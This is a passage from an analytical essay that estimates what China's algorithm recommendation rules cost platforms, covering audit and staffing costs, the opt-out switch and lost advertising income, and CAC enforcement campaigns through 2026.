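Staff and review systems are a continuing expense. Providers must regularly audit their algorithms, data and results, and have procedures for ethics review, content checks and security incidents. An illegal post proves that a content check has failed, as Xiong points out, but the effects of a recommendation algorithm appear only in statistics covering many users over a long time. A thorough audit is therefore expensive, and regulators will struggle to tell it from a superficial one. The only staffing figure available is from ByteDance's 2018 promise to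 add 4,000 content reviewers, which predated the Provisions and had another cause.

Platforms' staffing costs may still rise. In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China reopened consultation on a revision of the Internet Information Service Measures, one of the regulations the Provisions are based on. Under Article 12 of the new draft, providers would have to strengthen the management and training of their staff, especially those who review content for security.

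Algorithm filing is mostly paperwork, and the hours and legal fees it takes are not public. Much of the effort probably goes into interpreting the rules, which Liu criticises as vague. Companies also have to guess what an inspector will accept as a "convenient" way to switch off recommendations.

The drafters removed some of the uncertainty about user tags by dropping the draft's ban on discriminatory or biased ones. Wang Ying welcomes the change, considering that wording too broad and elastic, and finds the remaining ban on unlawful and harmful keywords more practical. It is more practical for a company's lawyers, though not necessarily for users who suspect that a tag works against them.

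### Advertising income and the default

Lost advertising income may be the largest cost, and it depends almost entirely on how many users opt out. A hypothetical platform that earns 40 per cent less from each user who turns off personalisation would lose 2 per cent of its income if 5 per cent of users opted out, and about a third if 84 per cent did.

When Apple began asking iPhone users whether they wanted to opt out of tracking, 84 per cent said yes, according to a commentary by the law scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2021). Zhang was writing about a different Chinese draft, published in November 2021, which would have required users to opt in to personalisation. She warned that ByteDance might have to weaken its algorithms.

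Shortly before the Provisions took effect, Zhang said in *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More…* that she expected them to have little effect on Chinese technology companies. She thought most consumers would not opt out, because they would not bother or would not know that they could. An opt-in rule, she said, could be "drastic and disruptive", and consumers would pay for it through charges for previously free apps and higher prices for goods.

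The comparison with Apple supports Zhang's point about defaults, but Apple's figure can't be applied directly to the Chinese switch. Apple's prompt covered tracking across other companies' apps and websites, while the Chinese switch covers what an app does with its own users, many of whom like the feed and would notice if it were gone. An opt-in prompt on Douyin might well get far fewer refusals.

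Xiong and Zhang agree that few people will find or use a hidden switch. Xiong concludes that the right could become empty words, while Zhang concludes that the cost to platforms is bearable. Xu and Cheng prefer opt-out systems for a separate reason. They think that people asked to opt in agree to whatever stands between them and the service, without really knowing what they are consenting to, and that a convenient way to refuse avoids this. Their argument holds only if refusing is in fact convenient.

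The rules may also be bearable because many of them are basic. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, in *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations*, described much of the 2021 draft as "common sense stuff", such as obeying the law, keeping data secure and monitoring one's systems. A well-run platform already did most of this. Her remark does not cover the more specific duties, which would require companies to redesign products.

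China kept its opt-out approach in the State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025. The regulations grew out of the draft that worried Zhang, but the final version has no separate opt-in for personalised recommendation. It requires an off switch that is easy to understand, find and use, and a way to delete user tags. Australia is considering the same approach. Its communications minister, Anika Wells, said in September 2026 that a bill would require platforms to let users turn the algorithm off, as Legal Daily reported in *澳大利亚或将允许用户关闭社交媒体算法选项* (2026).

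The number of Chinese users who have turned personalisation off since 2022 is not public, so nobody outside the platforms can check Zhang's forecast directly. Researchers are still studying what would persuade users to turn it off. In May 2025 an investigator at Peking University registered a trial, *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin's Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* (2025).

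### Enforcement since November 2024

Most of the evidence from the rules' first two and a half years concerns off switches that were hard to find. The campaign against algorithm abuses, which ran from November 2024 to February 2025, put more pressure on platforms to change the feeds themselves.

Most of the results the CAC announced in May 2025 were tools for adjusting a feed. Dou (2025) reports in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down* that Douyin let users review what they had recently watched and change their preferences. Xiaohongshu, a social shopping app, launched a similar tool and an "Explore More" button that takes users out of their usual content with one click. Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and the video site Bilibili also changed features.

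These tools are closer to the tag function in Article 17 than to the off switch. They are probably more useful for many users, since someone tired of baby videos can remove them and keep the football videos. They also suit the platforms, because the user stays in a personalised feed and keeps supplying data. A CAC official conceded at the time that the features were not being used effectively and that the recommended content was still of low quality, and promised regular inspections.

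The next round covered shopping, travel, delivery and ride-hailing platforms. In May 2026, three months after telling them to try out its negative list, the CAC reported that 14 of them had carried out 63 improvements and made 139 commitments, according to TechNode. These totals don't show how large the changes were or what they cost. The travel site Qunar promised to strengthen the way it obtains consent for personalised recommendations. This seems like a step towards the opt-in that Xiong wanted, but the pledge does not specify whether personalisation would be off until the user agrees. Meituan's measures included changes to its rules on overtime and order allocation, which are likely to cost more than adding a setting.

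So companies had to keep changing their products, a larger effect than Zhang's forecast would suggest. Yet people do not seem to spend less time on their apps. ByteDance's apps took more than 40 per cent of the time that people in China spent on the 50 largest apps and platforms in July 2026, up 7.3 percentage points in a year, according to Peng (2026), *Who Is Accountable for Society's Addiction to Scrolling?*, a collection of press comment in the *Beijing Review*. Users of its short-drama app Hongguo averaged 150 minutes a day. These figures do not measure profit, and nobody knows what they would have been without the rules, but they are hard to reconcile with the major impact that Huld expected.

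Two of the commentators in that collection take up Xiong's complaint more than four years later. Pan Gaofeng of the *Xinmin Evening News* sees a gap between the written rules and the products, and asks whether platforms could make the switch reachable from the first screen and turn autoplay off by default. Pan also wants algorithm filing to include a check on whether a design encourages excessive viewing, because platforms still measure success by completion rates and time spent. Jin Taiyan, writing for the *People's Daily* website, notes that Hongguo has stopped rewarding viewing time with credits and has added reminders to rest. Jin thinks one company's restraint is not enough and calls for uniform rules that regulators can verify.
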